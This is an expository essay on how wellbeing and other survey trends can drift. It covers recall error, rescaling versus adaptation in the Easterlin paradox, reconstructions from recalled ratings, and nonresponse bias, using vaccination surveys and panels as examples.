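Income is also much easier to look up or work out than a feeling. Blome and Augustin (2016), in *Measuring change in subjective wellbeing*, criticise a similar shortcut in a study of patients with multiple sclerosis. The study subtracted the error in patients' memory of whether they had used walking aids from the error in their memory of how tired they had been, and treated the remainder as a change in standards. Blome and Augustin object that recall depends heavily on what people are recalling, and that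 an earlier state of wellbeing is probably harder to remember than the use of a walking aid. In the morality data, the error did grow between ten and twenty years, which is another reason not to assume that the income result applies everywhere.

Blome and Augustin discuss two other ways to separate memory errors from changes in standards. In a recall test, people try to remember the answer they originally gave, and the difference between the remembered and original answers should reflect only forgetting. But people who can't remember their answer will probably use their current scale to rate how they think they felt, so changes in standards affect the recall test as well. In the other method, people describe the best and worst states they can imagine and, in a later wave, rate those descriptions on their current scale. This measures the change of scale without relying on memory, but participants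 found it hard to do.

Consistency and confidence are limited evidence that people remember their past satisfaction accurately. Prati and Senik asked their American sample twice, two weeks apart, how satisfied they had been five years earlier, and the averages agreed to within 0.05 points. A fixed but mistaken belief about the past would produce the same agreement. In a British sample, people were about as certain of their satisfaction a year ago as of their satisfaction now, giving a range of 16 points out of 100 for the past and 17 for the present. But Ross's students probably felt sure of their mistaken memories too.

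### A named year has a meaning, and it fades

Unlike "a year ago," 2019 is a landmark, the last year before the pandemic. People who compare their lives with 2019 may be thinking of life before the lockdowns in general, or of what they have since lost. A landmark can help people remember the right period, but it also encourages them to answer from a shared story about that period instead of from their own experience.

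German data show how much the choice of year matters. In 2022, participants in a long-running household panel rated how satisfied they had been in each earlier year, and Prati and Senik compared the averages of these recalled ratings with the ratings given at the time.

| Year | Rating at the time | Rating recalled in 2022 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.67 | 7.22 | 0.45 |
| 2018 | 7.59 | 7.29 | 0.30 |
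| 2019 | 7.61 | 7.17 | 0.44 |
| 2020 | 7.69 | 6.58 | 1.11 |

For the three years before the pandemic, the gap doesn't grow steadily with distance, which fits a roughly constant recall error combined with some change of scale. It more than doubles for 2020, the most recent year in the table. Prati and Senik think that Germans lowered their idea of the best possible life during the lockdowns and so gave a poor year a good rating, and that the recalled figure is closer to the truth. They point out that anxiety and depression rose by about a quarter worldwide. That makes it more believable that 2020 was a bad year, but Ross's account fits the table too, because by 2022 people knew that 2020 had been the pandemic year and could infer that they must have been unhappy.

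A survey that used 2020 as its base year would have shown a much larger improvement by 2022 than one that used 2019, because people recalled 2020 as 0.59 points worse. The choice of base year alone doesn't bias later changes, since the base stays the same in each wave. But the meaning of the year can change. People comparing their lives with 2019 were thinking about the pandemic in 2022, while a 50-year-old in 2040 may take the same question to be about being young.

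By 2045, many respondents won't be able to compare their lives with 2019. Everyone under 26 will have been born after that year, and most people in their thirties will have been children at the time. If survey staff exclude these people, the results will describe an ageing group instead of the whole population. If staff include them, some answers will be based on hearsay. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that people saw no moral decline between 40 years before their own birth and the year they were born, so answers about times people don't remember can differ systematically from other answers. Suppose people who remember the base year report an average gain of 1, and people who don't remember it report no change. If the share who don't remember it rises from 10 to 30 percent, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.7 even though nobody's life has changed. A rolling-base question that asks people to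 compare now with a year ago avoids this problem.

### When the fixed base is the better question

A fixed-base question is better than repeated present-tense questions when people's standards have moved by more than their recall error has grown. If a scale has shifted up by a full point since the base year, the present-tense trend is off by a point, which is worse than even South Africa's recall error of about 0.45. If standards have moved by only 0.1, a recall error of 0.12 makes the fixed-base question slightly less accurate. Fixed-base questions therefore work better over short periods that include a large event, such as an operation or a war, while present-tense questions work better over long periods without one.

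Some evidence suggests that comparisons capture changes that ratings miss. Among 990 British people interviewed in 2023 and 2024, life events such as a new job or a paid-off debt explained about 3 percent of the change in present-tense ratings, but 10 to 11 percent of the change that Prati and Senik calculated with the help of recall. However, someone who has just reported a promotion may infer that last year was worse rather than remember it, which would also produce this pattern. Their German result is harder to explain this way, because the recall-based change also predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year, and predicted it better than the change in ratings did. Even so, couples who are happy now may be inclined to remember an improvement.

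In ordinary times, the gain from such comparisons may be small. Kaiser's *Using Memories to Assess the Intrapersonal Comparability of Wellbeing Reports* used British panel members' memories of the previous year to correct for changes in how they used the scale. Losing a job or a spouse changed people's scale use considerably, and in the same direction as it changed their satisfaction. But the corrections generally did not change the sign or statistical significance of the results.

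A fixed-base question is also the only option when there is no earlier wave to compare against, as is often the case when researchers study how a flood or a factory closure changed people's lives. They should ask about something people can remember concretely, such as whether they had a job or could climb the stairs, and keep the wording identical in every wave. Scharbert et al. (2025) found that people's best, worst and most recent moments disproportionately influence how happy they think they were, and that the size of this influence depends on the question's wording. Changing the wording would therefore change the recall error, which would look like a change in people's lives.

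When an earlier wave exists, the safest design keeps the present-tense question and adds a comparison with the past. Prati and Senik recommend asking about the present first and the past immediately afterwards, with a lag that matches the interval between waves. They also recommend asking about two weeks ago at least once to estimate the recall error. This suits a rolling base, where the comparison date moves forward with each wave. A survey that prefers a fixed base can do something similar by asking the present-tense question in the base year, then asking the same people to recall that year after several different intervals and comparing their recollections with their original answers.

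## Getting used to change, or grading more strictly: the flat happiness trend

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans said they were happier than poorer ones, but that average reported happiness showed little net trend as the country grew richer. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. Easterlin later concluded that "raising the incomes of all does not increase the happiness of all." That conclusion depends on the survey trend being accurate. If people graded their lives more strictly as their lives improved, average ratings could stay flat even though people had become happier.

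### How flat is the trend?

O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, gives the modern version of the claim. At any one time, richer people and richer countries are happier, but countries whose economies grow faster over the long run don't gain happiness any faster. This version allows happiness to rise, and most countries with long data series do show some increase, but the size of the increase is only weakly related to economic growth.

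The largest test, by O'Connor and Easterlin, covers up to 123 countries. Even the strongest relationship they found implies that a country would have to grow one percentage point a year faster for about a century to raise average happiness by one point. The relationship is weak in poor countries too. In Nigeria, for example, GDP more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell.

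The test uses periods of at least ten years, and preferably longer, because happiness drops in recessions and recovers with the economy, so a short series can show a link between income and happiness that disappears later. For the same reason, O'Connor and Easterlin treat 13 countries separately. One is Slovenia, where surveys began only after the collapse of communism and so recorded only the recovery.

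Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, the best-known critics among economists, argued in 2008 that reported happiness does rise with national income, and that some series look flat only because the survey changed over time. O'Connor replies that many critics study short-run swings or one country at a time, which is a different question. His point about method is fair, though he co-wrote the main test.

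Average life satisfaction in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 6.58 in 1959 and 7.28 in 2008, but the increases came when one survey programme replaced another. Prati and Senik see no clear trend within any one programme. The two sides therefore disagree about only a few tenths of a point, and the meaning of the scale may have shifted by more than that.

### Two explanations that predict the same answers

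Suppose someone rates their life a 7 in 1990. By 2020 their circumstances have improved enough that they would give it a 9 by their old standards, but their aspirations have also risen by two points.

Under hedonic adaptation, satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they aspire to. The gap hasn't changed, so a person feels as satisfied as before and still says 7. Under rescaling, the person really is more satisfied, at 9, but their standard for every rating has risen by two points, so they also say 7.

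| | Hedonic adaptation | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in 1990 | 7 | 7 |
| Satisfaction in 2020 | 7 | 9 |
| Rating given in 1990 | 7 | 7 |
| Rating given in 2020 | 7 | 7 |
| Rating given in 2020 to life in 1990 | 5 | 5 |
| Drift in the ratings | 0 | −2 |

A survey can collect only the three ratings, and they are the same in both columns. Asking people how satisfied they used to be doesn't separate the two explanations. Easterlin thought that people answer by remembering how they lived and judging it by today's aspirations, rather than by recalling the feeling, which makes 1990 look like a 5. Under rescaling, they correctly remember feeling satisfied at a level of 7, which is also a 5 on today's stricter scale. Both explanations can also account for why people usually expect to be happier in future. They may not foresee that their aspirations will rise, or they may really become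 happier but grade more strictly by then.

Prati and Senik write the difference in terms of where aspirations enter:

adaptation: rating = report(feeling(circumstances, aspirations))

rescaling: rating = report(feeling(circumstances), aspirations)

Under adaptation, the way people turn feelings into scores never changes, so the flat trend is valid for feelings, but it would be wrong to conclude that people's lives haven't improved. Under rescaling, people do become happier, but they also grade more strictly, and the two changes cancel out. Adaptation would leave a government little hope of raising national happiness for good, while rescaling would give it reason to think it can.

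The modern version of the paradox compares countries, which gives it some protection against rescaling. If people everywhere graded more strictly at the same pace, every country's trend would be too low by the same amount, and fast-growing countries would still show no advantage over slow-growing ones. The comparison is biased only if grading tightens faster where the economy grows faster. This is the kind of rescaling economists have most reason to expect. Many surveys define the top of the scale as "the best possible life for you", and the economist Angus Deaton has argued that this standard rises with living standards.

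### Do people get used to misfortune?

The most famous evidence for adaptation is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues. It found that people paralysed in accidents "rated themselves significantly less happy in general than controls", yet people often cite it as proof that such victims soon become as happy as before. The confusion may come from the paper's next sentence, which says that the victims' ratings were still above the midpoint of the scale and that they "did not appear nearly as unhappy as might have been expected". The study also compared different groups at one time, so it couldn't have shown a recovery.

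The accident victims rated their lives before the accident much higher than the control group rated its own past. Prati and Senik interpret this to mean that the accident lowered the victims' idea of a good life, so they rated their old lives higher on the new scale. Nostalgia would produce the same result.

Panels are better suited to the question. In *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008), Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee followed people who became disabled and found that their life satisfaction recovered only in part. In the same year, Andrew Clark, Ed Diener, Yannis Georgellis and Richard Lucas reported in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* that people's ratings eventually return close to their earlier level after most major life events, including the death of a partner, but not after unemployment.

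These studies show that people's ratings recover, but their feelings may not have. Suppose someone's satisfaction falls from 8 to 4 after an accident and stays there. If their idea of the best possible life gradually falls from 10 to 7 on the old scale, while the worst stays at 0, their rating will climb from 4 to 5.7. A researcher would conclude that they had got used to almost half of the loss, when their satisfaction hadn't recovered at all.

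Kaiser's study of British panel members tested for this using a survey that asked them every year whether they were more satisfied than a year ago, less satisfied or about the same. Someone who gives a 7 in both years but says they have become less satisfied must be grading more leniently, provided their memory is right. Correcting for such changes after job loss and widowhood rarely overturned a result, which suggests that ratings understate these losses but are not useless. The answers show only the direction of a change, so they give limited information about how many points a person's scale moved.

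Evidence from a migration lottery doesn't settle the matter either. New Zealand admits some migrants by ballot, which lets researchers compare winners with similar people who lost. The winners' real incomes rose a lot and they said their position was better than before they moved, yet they didn't rate their wellbeing higher. Steven Stillman and colleagues, who ran the study, attribute this to rescaling, but Prati and Senik point out that adaptation explains it equally well. Random selection rules out the possibility that winners were different to begin with, but winning may still have changed their aspirations.

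### Rebuilding American happiness from recalled ratings

In 1959 the psychologist Hadley Cantril asked Americans to imagine a ladder with the worst possible life for them at step 0 and the best at step 10. He asked which step they were on and which they had been on five years earlier. The polling company Gallup kept asking both questions, and Prati and Senik recovered 19 of these surveys, from 1959 to 2008, for a paper in the *Journal of Public Economics*. They grouped the surveys into ten five-year periods.

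The correction works one step at a time. In 1959–63 the average rating was 6.59. In 1964–68 people rated their present lives 6.81 and their lives five years earlier 5.92, which is 0.67 below the rating given at the time. Prati and Senik subtract 0.12 for memory error, a figure from their two-week recall test, leaving 0.55. If the scale has simply shifted, people in 1964–68 were grading 0.55 points more strictly, and their 6.81 becomes 7.36 on the original scale.

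If the scale has stretched instead, the calculation uses a ratio. Dividing 6.59 by 6.04 (the recalled 5.92 plus 0.12) gives 1.09, so each step on the ladder is now worth 1.09 old steps, and 6.81 becomes 7.43. Repeating this for the eight remaining periods gives the corrected series. These are some of the periods:

| Period | Rating of the present | Rating of five years earlier | Corrected, if the scale shifts | Corrected, if the scale stretches |
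|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–63 | 6.59 | 5.91 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| 1969–73 | 6.52 | 5.62 | 8.13 | 8.43 |
| 1979–83 | 6.57 | 5.84 | 9.63 | 10.75 |
| 1989–93 | 6.49 | 6.07 | 10.45 | 12.23 |
| 1999–2003 | 6.87 | 6.22 | 12.27 | 16.20 |
| 2004–08 | 7.11 | 6.57 | 12.68 | 17.21 |

Corrected happiness roughly doubles if the scale only shifts, and rises about 2.5 times if it only stretches. Real GDP per person rose about 2.7 times over the same periods, so on these figures the paradox disappears.

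Readers who want to repeat the calculation should watch for a misprint. In the shift-only case the formula is

corrected rating = rating now + sum of (earlier rating − recalled rating) − number of steps × memory error

The discussion paper prints a plus sign before the last term, but it should be a minus sign because each gap includes the memory error, which has to be subtracted. Prati and Senik use the minus sign in their October 2024 conference slides and in their published tables. With a plus sign, the final figure would be 14.8 instead of 12.7.

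The corrected figures are hard to take literally. Both versions put the average American of 2004–08 above 10 on the 1959 ladder, which would mean a better life than the best that people in 1959 thought possible. In the shift-only version, the worst possible life of 2004–08 would have scored 5.57 on the old ladder, only a point below the average life of 1959–63. Prati and Senik call the assumptions behind both the raw and the corrected series implausibly extreme and expect the truth to lie between them.

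The researchers also present the shift-only and stretch-only results as lower and upper limits for a scale that both shifts and stretches. These limits hold only if people who feel better raise their idea of the best possible life at least as fast as their idea of the worst, and don't lower their idea of the worst. In 2024, the researchers asked 1,627 Americans how both ideas had changed over five years. Thirty percent said that neither had changed. The most common change, reported by 18 percent, was a higher idea of the best possible life and a lower idea of the worst. In those cases the stretch-only figure is no longer an upper limit, because each step on the ladder has grown by more than the calculation accounts for.

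An alternative calculation estimates both movements at once from the spread of people's answers. It puts corrected happiness at 18.5 in 2004–08, but it depends on an assumption about how noisy people's memories are. Halving the assumed noise turns several of the stretches into slight contractions. Prati and Senik rightly consider this version less reliable than the simpler ones.

### The pandemic and the war in Ukraine

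The same method can also lower a trend. A quarterly survey in France asks people to rate their lives now and a year ago. Average satisfaction rose from 6.60 in 2019 to 6.72 in 2020, the year of the lockdowns. People interviewed in 2020 also rated the previous year 6.72. After subtracting the memory error, Prati and Senik get a slight fall of 0.11 points instead of a rise. The German ratings described earlier show a bigger drop.

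In 2021, people in France rated the present 6.55 and the previous year only 5.96, so the corrected figure jumps by about half a point and ends up roughly 0.4 above its 2019 level. The French may have been happier in 2021 than before the pandemic, but it seems more likely that 2020 looked worse in hindsight than it had felt at the time, as may have happened in Germany. Because each corrected figure builds on the one before, such an overreaction raises the figures for every later year, and part of the rise between 2016 and 2023 may come from the 2021 comparison alone.

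The Ukrainian result is more convincing. Ukrainians rated their lives 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, more than a year into the full-scale Russian invasion. But in 2023 they rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56. The corrected rating for 2023 is 3.26 if the scale has shrunk and 2.66 if it has shifted down. Faulty memory could explain the whole fall only if Ukrainians had overrated their former lives by 1.9 points, far more than any memory error measured for life satisfaction. War may well make people idealise the years before it, so the true fall could be smaller than the correction implies, but few people would believe that Ukrainians felt the same in 2023 as in 2018.

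### How much misremembering would erase the rise?

The reconstruction still assumes a constant bias. It replaces the assumption that people grade the same way in every wave with the assumption that they misremember by the same amount, however long ago the period was and whichever decade they were living in.

The tables show how much depends on it. In the shift-only case, each five-year step adds the difference between people's present rating and their recalled rating, minus the memory error. Over the nine steps these differences add up to 7.18 points, so

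corrected rise = 7.18 − 9 × memory error

The corrected rise is 6.1 points with an error of 0.12, 0.52 points with an error of 0.74, and zero with an error of 0.80. The raw ratings also rose by 0.52 points, so with an error of 0.74 the correction would have no effect over the whole period. The stretch-only case gives the same two thresholds, 0.74 and 0.80.

Prati and Senik tried errors up to 0.6, five times their own estimate, and report that happiness still clearly rises. It does, but with an error of 0.6 the rise in the shift-only case is 1.8 points, or 27 percent, far short of doubling. The table's figures for 1998 are also inconsistent, with averages of 7.10 for the present and 5.70 for five years earlier but a difference of 0.40 instead of 1.40. If 0.40 is the correct difference, the two thresholds fall to 0.69 and 0.63, and an error of 0.6 would leave a rise of only 0.8 points.

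It is unclear whether a five-year recall error of 0.7 is plausible, because nobody has measured the error in recalled life satisfaction over that long in a way that separates it from rescaling. An error of 0.7 is six times the American estimate and about one and a half times the South African one, but both estimates come from recall over two weeks. The income test went back only two years and didn't involve feelings.

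Easterlin's account of recall makes this a serious limitation. If people remember their old circumstances but judge them by today's aspirations, the error should be close to zero over two weeks, because circumstances hardly change in that time, and should grow with every year of rising incomes. A two-week test can't detect that kind of error. The income test can't either, because people must remember their old income correctly to judge the past by it. On Easterlin's view, each gap is entirely error, so the corrected series reverts to the flat one.

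Another problem is that people age between surveys. In an economy without growth where workers earn more with experience, most would truthfully say that they earn more than five years ago. The average wage would stay the same, because well-paid older workers retire and low-paid young ones replace them. Adding up the personal gains from survey to survey would show growth that never happened. The American polls questioned new samples each time, so the reconstruction has the same weakness. If aging accounts for 0.2 points of each perceived improvement, it adds 1.8 points over nine steps. If satisfaction falls as people age, the error goes the other way.

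Some of the method's other findings also depend on the size of the memory error. In the German panel, parents rated their lives 0.15 points lower after having a child, but the corrected change is an increase of 0.20 if the scale stretches. Prati and Senik suggest that this explains why people choose to have children although their ratings fall. With a memory error of 0.24 instead of 0.12, the increase shrinks to 0.08 and is no longer statistically significant. With an error of 0.6, it becomes a fall of 0.25. A small error matters a lot in these yearly comparisons because the changes are small.

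### Do life events move ratings less than they used to?

Another approach doesn't rely on memory. If the happiness scale has stretched, each point covers a wider range of happiness, so the same event should change people's ratings by fewer points than it used to. Harrison (2025) tests this in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* with about 650,000 observations from the German household panel between 1991 and 2022, when incomes rose steadily and average life satisfaction stayed near 7.

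Harrison started with 13 life events and kept the five with data from the start and a clear effect in every five-year period: unemployment, the death of a partner, separation, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. For each event, Harrison measured how much a person's rating changed from the year before. The effect of losing a job fell from 0.6 points to 0.3. The effects of a new relationship and of moving in with a partner also weakened. Harrison finds that the average effect, with more weight given to the more precisely measured effects, was about 35 percent smaller in 2020–22 than in 1991–95.

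If the events still hurt or please people as much as they used to, each step on the scale must now equal 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.54, old steps. If the bottom of the scale hasn't moved either, an average rating of 7.4 today corresponds to about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. That is a stretch of about 1.5 percent a year. Prati and Senik's stretch-only figures come to about 2 percent a year in the United States and 1.9 percent in France. These very different methods give similar results, although each could be wrong for its own reasons.

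One objection is that events may really affect people less now. Losing a job may hurt less if it carries less stigma, and moving in with a partner may mean less if more couples do it early. To allow for this, Harrison lets the effects vary with age and with how common each event is in a person's region and age group. The average effect still shrinks. It also shrinks when the analysis covers only the first time an event happens to someone, or treats good and bad events separately. Harrison argues that rescaling is more plausible than a separate explanation for each event. That may be right, but unemployment and moving in together show the clearest change, and their social meaning could easily have changed in thirty years.

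If the scale had stretched and nothing else had changed, the effects of all five events should have shrunk by the same percentage. But the effect of separation was stable, and the estimated effect of a partner's death grew by 17 percent. The margin of error for bereavement runs from a fall of about 37 percent to a rise of 72 percent, so a fall of 35 percent is only just within it. The evidence for a stretched scale therefore comes from three events, two of which concern new relationships.

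Harrison's results also fit poorly with the usual theory that people rescale because their standards tighten as incomes rise. If that were the reason, adjusting for income should make the shrinkage disappear. It didn't, and neither did adjusting for the incomes of comparable people. So if the scale has stretched, the cause is probably something other than money. The corrected series also rises faster than German GDP after 2015, which neither theory easily explains.

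Like any method based on differences, this one can't detect a shift in the scale. Harrison calculates that if the scale had stretched as estimated but also shifted down by about four points, average happiness would still be around 7. The study therefore gives no margin of error for the corrected level and describes a figure of about 50 percent underreporting as uncertain.

### Comparing ratings with moods

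In 2006, Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger tested for rescaling another way. A changing idea of the best possible life should affect how people rate their lives as a whole, but not how they report their moods. They found that life circumstances had similar effects on both, so they concluded there was little evidence of rescaling.

That comparison is more useful for differences between people than for trends. If everyone grades their life a little more strictly each year, people interviewed in the same year are still comparable, and circumstances will seem to matter as much as ever. Tracking both mood and life ratings over decades would be more informative. If people have been grading more strictly, their moods should have improved while their life ratings stayed flat, whereas if they have adapted, both should be flat. Even then, people's use of the mood scale can drift too.

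## Changes in who answers and how they are asked

An average can rise because different people are answering, even if nobody feels better or rates more generously. Suppose a country has two groups, who rate their lives 8 and 5 in every wave. If each group makes up half of the respondents in the first wave, the average is 6.5. If the happier group makes up 70 percent in the second wave, the average rises to 7.1.

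Researchers can split any change in an average into a part that happens within groups and a part that comes from the mix of groups. Demographers have done this since Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955. For each group, they calculate

within-group part = average of its two shares × change in its rating

composition part = change in its share × average of its two ratings

and then add up each part over all the groups. In the example, the within-group part is zero and the composition part is 0.2 × 8 − 0.2 × 5, or 0.6. The parts can also pull in opposite directions. If both groups had become 0.4 points less satisfied, the within-group part would be −0.4 and the composition part still 0.6. The average would rise from 6.5 to 6.7 although everyone's satisfaction had fallen.

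The composition part is an error to the extent that the mix changed in the sample but not in the population. If the happier group really grew from half of the population to 70 percent, the true average rose by 0.6 and the survey's trend is correct, even though no individual is happier. If the population is still split evenly and some members of the less happy group have stopped answering, the whole 0.6 is drift. If the population moved to 60/40, the true average is 6.8 and half of the rise is drift. The survey answers look the same in all three cases. Comparing the sample with a census can distinguish them, but only for groups that a census counts, such as age groups.

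With two groups, the bias from an unrepresentative mix is

bias = (happier group's share of respondents − its share of the population) × gap between the groups' averages

which gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 in the second wave if the population is still evenly split. This bias drifts when people's willingness to answer changes. It also drifts when willingness stays the same and the groups move apart, and the American vaccination campaign of 2021 shows how large that effect can be.

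### The dispute over vaccination surveys

Kreuter and colleagues advised using the Facebook symptom survey to study change over time. The vaccination campaign allowed a rare check on that advice because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept a running count of first doses. Bradley and colleagues compared that count with three surveys between January and May 2021.

| Survey | Respondents | Recruitment | Overstatement by mid-May 2021 |
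|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook survey, run by Carnegie Mellon University | 250,000 a week | Invitations to a random sample of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Household Pulse, run by the Census Bureau | 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to households whose contact details the bureau held | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos poll | 1,000 per wave | A standing panel recruited by post, with tablets for people who had no internet access | 4.2 points |

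The errors were only a few points in January, but the Facebook survey's estimate in May was 14 to 20 points too high, even if the CDC's count was off by 5 percent. Bradley and colleagues concluded that bias affects estimates of change as well as level, contrary to the designers' advice.

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped build the Facebook survey, had already replied to an earlier draft of the paper. They agreed that the survey overstated vaccination but objected to treating the growing error as a sign that the data were getting worse. Their example divides the population into a willing half and a reluctant half. Reluctant people are half as likely to have had the vaccine and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. If 2 percent of the willing half respond, 0.5 percent of the reluctant half do. In a population of 10,000, that gives 100 willing and 25 reluctant respondents, so 80 percent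 of respondents are willing.

| | Early in the campaign | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated, willing half | 20% | 80% |
| Vaccinated, reluctant half | 10% | 40% |
| True rate in the population | 15% | 60% |
| Rate among respondents | 18% | 72% |
| Overstatement | 3 points | 12 points |

Nobody's willingness to answer changes in this model, yet the error quadruples. The survey always shows 1.2 times the true rate. (The formula for the bias in their appendix has one sign reversed, which would make the survey understate vaccination. It needs 1 minus the willing group's share where it has the share minus 1.)

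A somewhat larger difference between the halves produces errors close to those that Bradley and colleagues measured. If members of the reluctant half are a third as likely as the others to have had the vaccine, the multiplier is 1.3, and true rates of 15 and 60 percent appear as 19.5 and 78 percent. The overstatement grows from 4.5 points to 18. The rise in vaccination alone could therefore explain the growing error, though this doesn't prove that the response pattern was steady.

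Part of the dispute concerns a statistic called the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the population between answering the survey and the answer itself. Bradley and colleagues use it to break an error into three factors:

error = correlation × √((N − n) ÷ n) × standard deviation of the true values

Here N is the size of the population and n is the number of respondents. Bradley and colleagues found that the correlation rose during the spring in both large surveys, and attributed most of the growing error to this rise. In Reinhart and Tibshirani's model, with 30,000 respondents a day and 250 million adults, the correlation is 0.0009 when the true rate is 15 percent and 0.0027 when it is 60 percent. The correlation triples even though response behaviour doesn't change, so a rising correlation can't show that a survey has deteriorated. Bradley and colleagues accept this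 in the methods section of the published paper.

The two teams therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Bradley and colleagues are right about how many people had a first dose during the spring, because a true rise of 45 points would look like 54 whether or not response behaviour changed. Reinhart and Tibshirani are right that the error doesn't show a decline in the survey's quality. But their model also undermines the advice that came with the data, which assumed the bias would stay at a fixed number of points. Here, constant response behaviour produces a bias that is a fixed percentage of the true value, so the survey gets the fourfold growth right but overstates the size of the rise.

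Reinhart and Tibshirani note that the Axios–Ipsos poll worded its question differently, which may have made it easier for people to admit to being unvaccinated. But a constant rate of false claims can't explain an error that grows. If 10 percent of unvaccinated people always claimed to have had a dose, the overstatement would shrink from 8.5 points to 4 as the true rate rose from 15 to 60 percent, because fewer people would be left to make the false claim. Growing social pressure to claim a dose could explain a growing error.

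### When the multiplier stops working

The multiplier stays at 1.2 only if the reluctant half's rate is always 50 percent of the willing half's. If both rates had instead risen by the same number of points, the gap between them would have stayed the same, and so would the bias in points. Steady response behaviour can therefore produce either constant or proportional bias, depending on how the two groups' rates change.

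The response pattern that exaggerated the campaign's progress in spring can understate later progress by more than half. Suppose the willing half reaches 100 percent while the reluctant half is at 50. The true rate is then 75 percent, and the survey shows 90. Only the reluctant half can still rise, and if it reaches 80 percent, the true rate is 90 and the survey shows 96. A real rise of 15 points appears as a rise of 6.

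When Reinhart and Tibshirani plotted the survey's estimates against the official rates for each state, they found roughly straight lines for the first few months, as the model predicts. In April and May the lines began to flatten. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that hesitant people may have become more willing both to get vaccinated and to answer surveys, or that the official figures began to include children aged 12 and older, whom the survey doesn't cover. The lines would also flatten if the willing group were running out of unvaccinated members.

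In *The US COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*, Salomon, Reinhart and colleagues (2021) also defend using the survey's data for trends, and observe that its shortage of less educated respondents stayed consistent. After weighting, 4 percent of respondents had not finished high school, compared with 12 percent in census data. But a consistent shortage biases the estimate by the same amount over time only if the gap in outcomes between education groups also stays the same. If people without a high school diploma lag 5 points behind everyone else in vaccination, the 8-point shortage adds 0.4 points to the estimated vaccination rate. If the gap later grows to 25 points, the same shortage adds 2 points.

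### What the Facebook survey tracked well

Reinhart and Tibshirani also compared the survey with the CDC's figures within each state. They used the Kendall correlation, which takes every pair of dates and checks whether the same date has the higher rate in both series. Most states scored above 0.8, which means this was true for more than 90 percent of the pairs. Wyoming had the lowest score, 0.66, or about 83 percent of the pairs. This is good evidence that the survey got the direction of change right, but the test was easy because the share of people who have had a first dose can only go up. A survey that rose a little each week would score a perfect 1 even if it got the size of every rise wrong.

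Symptoms are a better test because they come and go. Salomon and colleagues found that reports of a lost sense of smell rose, peaked and fell with COVID-19 hospital admissions over a year with several waves of infection.

Yang and colleagues measured how well the Facebook survey captured weekly changes in American vaccination between February and May 2021. Its estimate of the vaccinated share was typically off by 12.8 percentage points, but its estimate of the weekly change was off by only 0.7 points. The survey was about as accurate as a random sample of 15 people for the vaccinated share, 10,000 for the weekly change, and 18,000 for the relative change. If the bias was proportional, we would expect the relative change to be the most accurate of the three.

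In the model with a multiplier of 1.2, a true rise from 15 to 60 percent over thirteen weeks is about 3.5 points a week, and the survey overstates each week's rise by 0.7 points. Because these small weekly errors are all in the same direction, they add up to 9 points over the full period.

### Falling response rates

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had a response rate of 36 percent in its telephone polls in 1997 and 6 percent in 2018. A low rate does no harm by itself, because the bias also depends on how respondents differ from everyone else:

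bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

If people who answered Pew's calls had always been 0.5 points more satisfied with life than people who didn't, the overstatement would have grown from 0.32 points to 0.47 over those 21 years. A further fall in the response rate from 6 percent to 1 percent would add only 0.025 points. So if that difference is stable, most of the drift happens while response rates are falling from high to middling levels. But there is little reason to expect it to be stable, since the people who still answer after most others have stopped may be unusual in new ways.

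The order in which people reply gives some idea of how those who answer a survey differ from those who don't. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) examines a survey of US government staff in which about a third of the sample responded over six weeks. Among those replying, the share who were not satisfied fell from 35 to 27 percent as the weeks passed. Dissatisfied employees apparently replied sooner, which the usual adjustment for known characteristics had not revealed. If the decline continued at the same pace through the remaining two-thirds of the sample, the share would fall by another 16 points. The paper describes this as likely but notes that the trend could stop or even reverse.

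When dissatisfied people tend to reply to a survey first, a change in when it closes or who replies can create a false trend. If one wave closes after two weeks and the next after six, dissatisfaction will seem to have fallen because the second wave includes more late replies. If the people who used to reply late stop replying at all, dissatisfaction will seem to have risen.

Dissatisfied people can also be more reluctant to answer. Lafférs (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, studied the 2024 round of the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, where response rates were 33.4 percent in person and 37.7 percent online. On one question about satisfaction, respondents who were more reluctant to take part were more often dissatisfied, with an estimated correlation of about 0.47. On other questions the correlation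 was close to zero. A fall in the response rate can therefore distort some trends in a survey but not others.

### People who leave a panel

A panel avoids comparing different samples, but some members drop out, and they may not be typical. *The stability of life satisfaction in a 15-year follow-up of adult Finns* compares 9,679 people who rated their life satisfaction at all three measurements with people who missed at least one. At the start, those who stayed averaged 8.23 and the others 8.61, on a scale where lower scores mean greater satisfaction. Those who stayed were also more likely to be women and to live with a partner, and less likely to smoke.

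A careless comparison would make this difference look like a change over time. If 60 percent of the original members stay, the starting average for everyone is 8.38, and the stayers' later average is 0.15 points higher even if nobody's satisfaction has changed. Researchers can avoid the error by following only the people who took part throughout, as the Finnish study did when it found a slight decline over the fifteen years. That gives a correct trend for those who stayed but not for Finns in general, because people whose lives got worse may have been more likely to drop out.

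### People who have answered before

Answering a survey can also change how people answer later ones, an effect researchers call panel conditioning. Panel members may learn that saying yes leads to follow-up questions, or start to think more about the subject between interviews.

The Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, interviews each household eight times. Every month an eighth of the sample is in its first interview, another eighth in its second, and so on. Each eighth should represent the whole country, but the unemployment rate is higher among people in their early interviews than in their later ones. Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, describes work by Alan Krueger, Alexandre Mas and Xiaotong Niu, who found that this gap grew after 1993. Adjusting for nonresponse accounted for more than a third of the growth.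 The rest may come from conditioning or from kinds of nonresponse that the adjustment missed.

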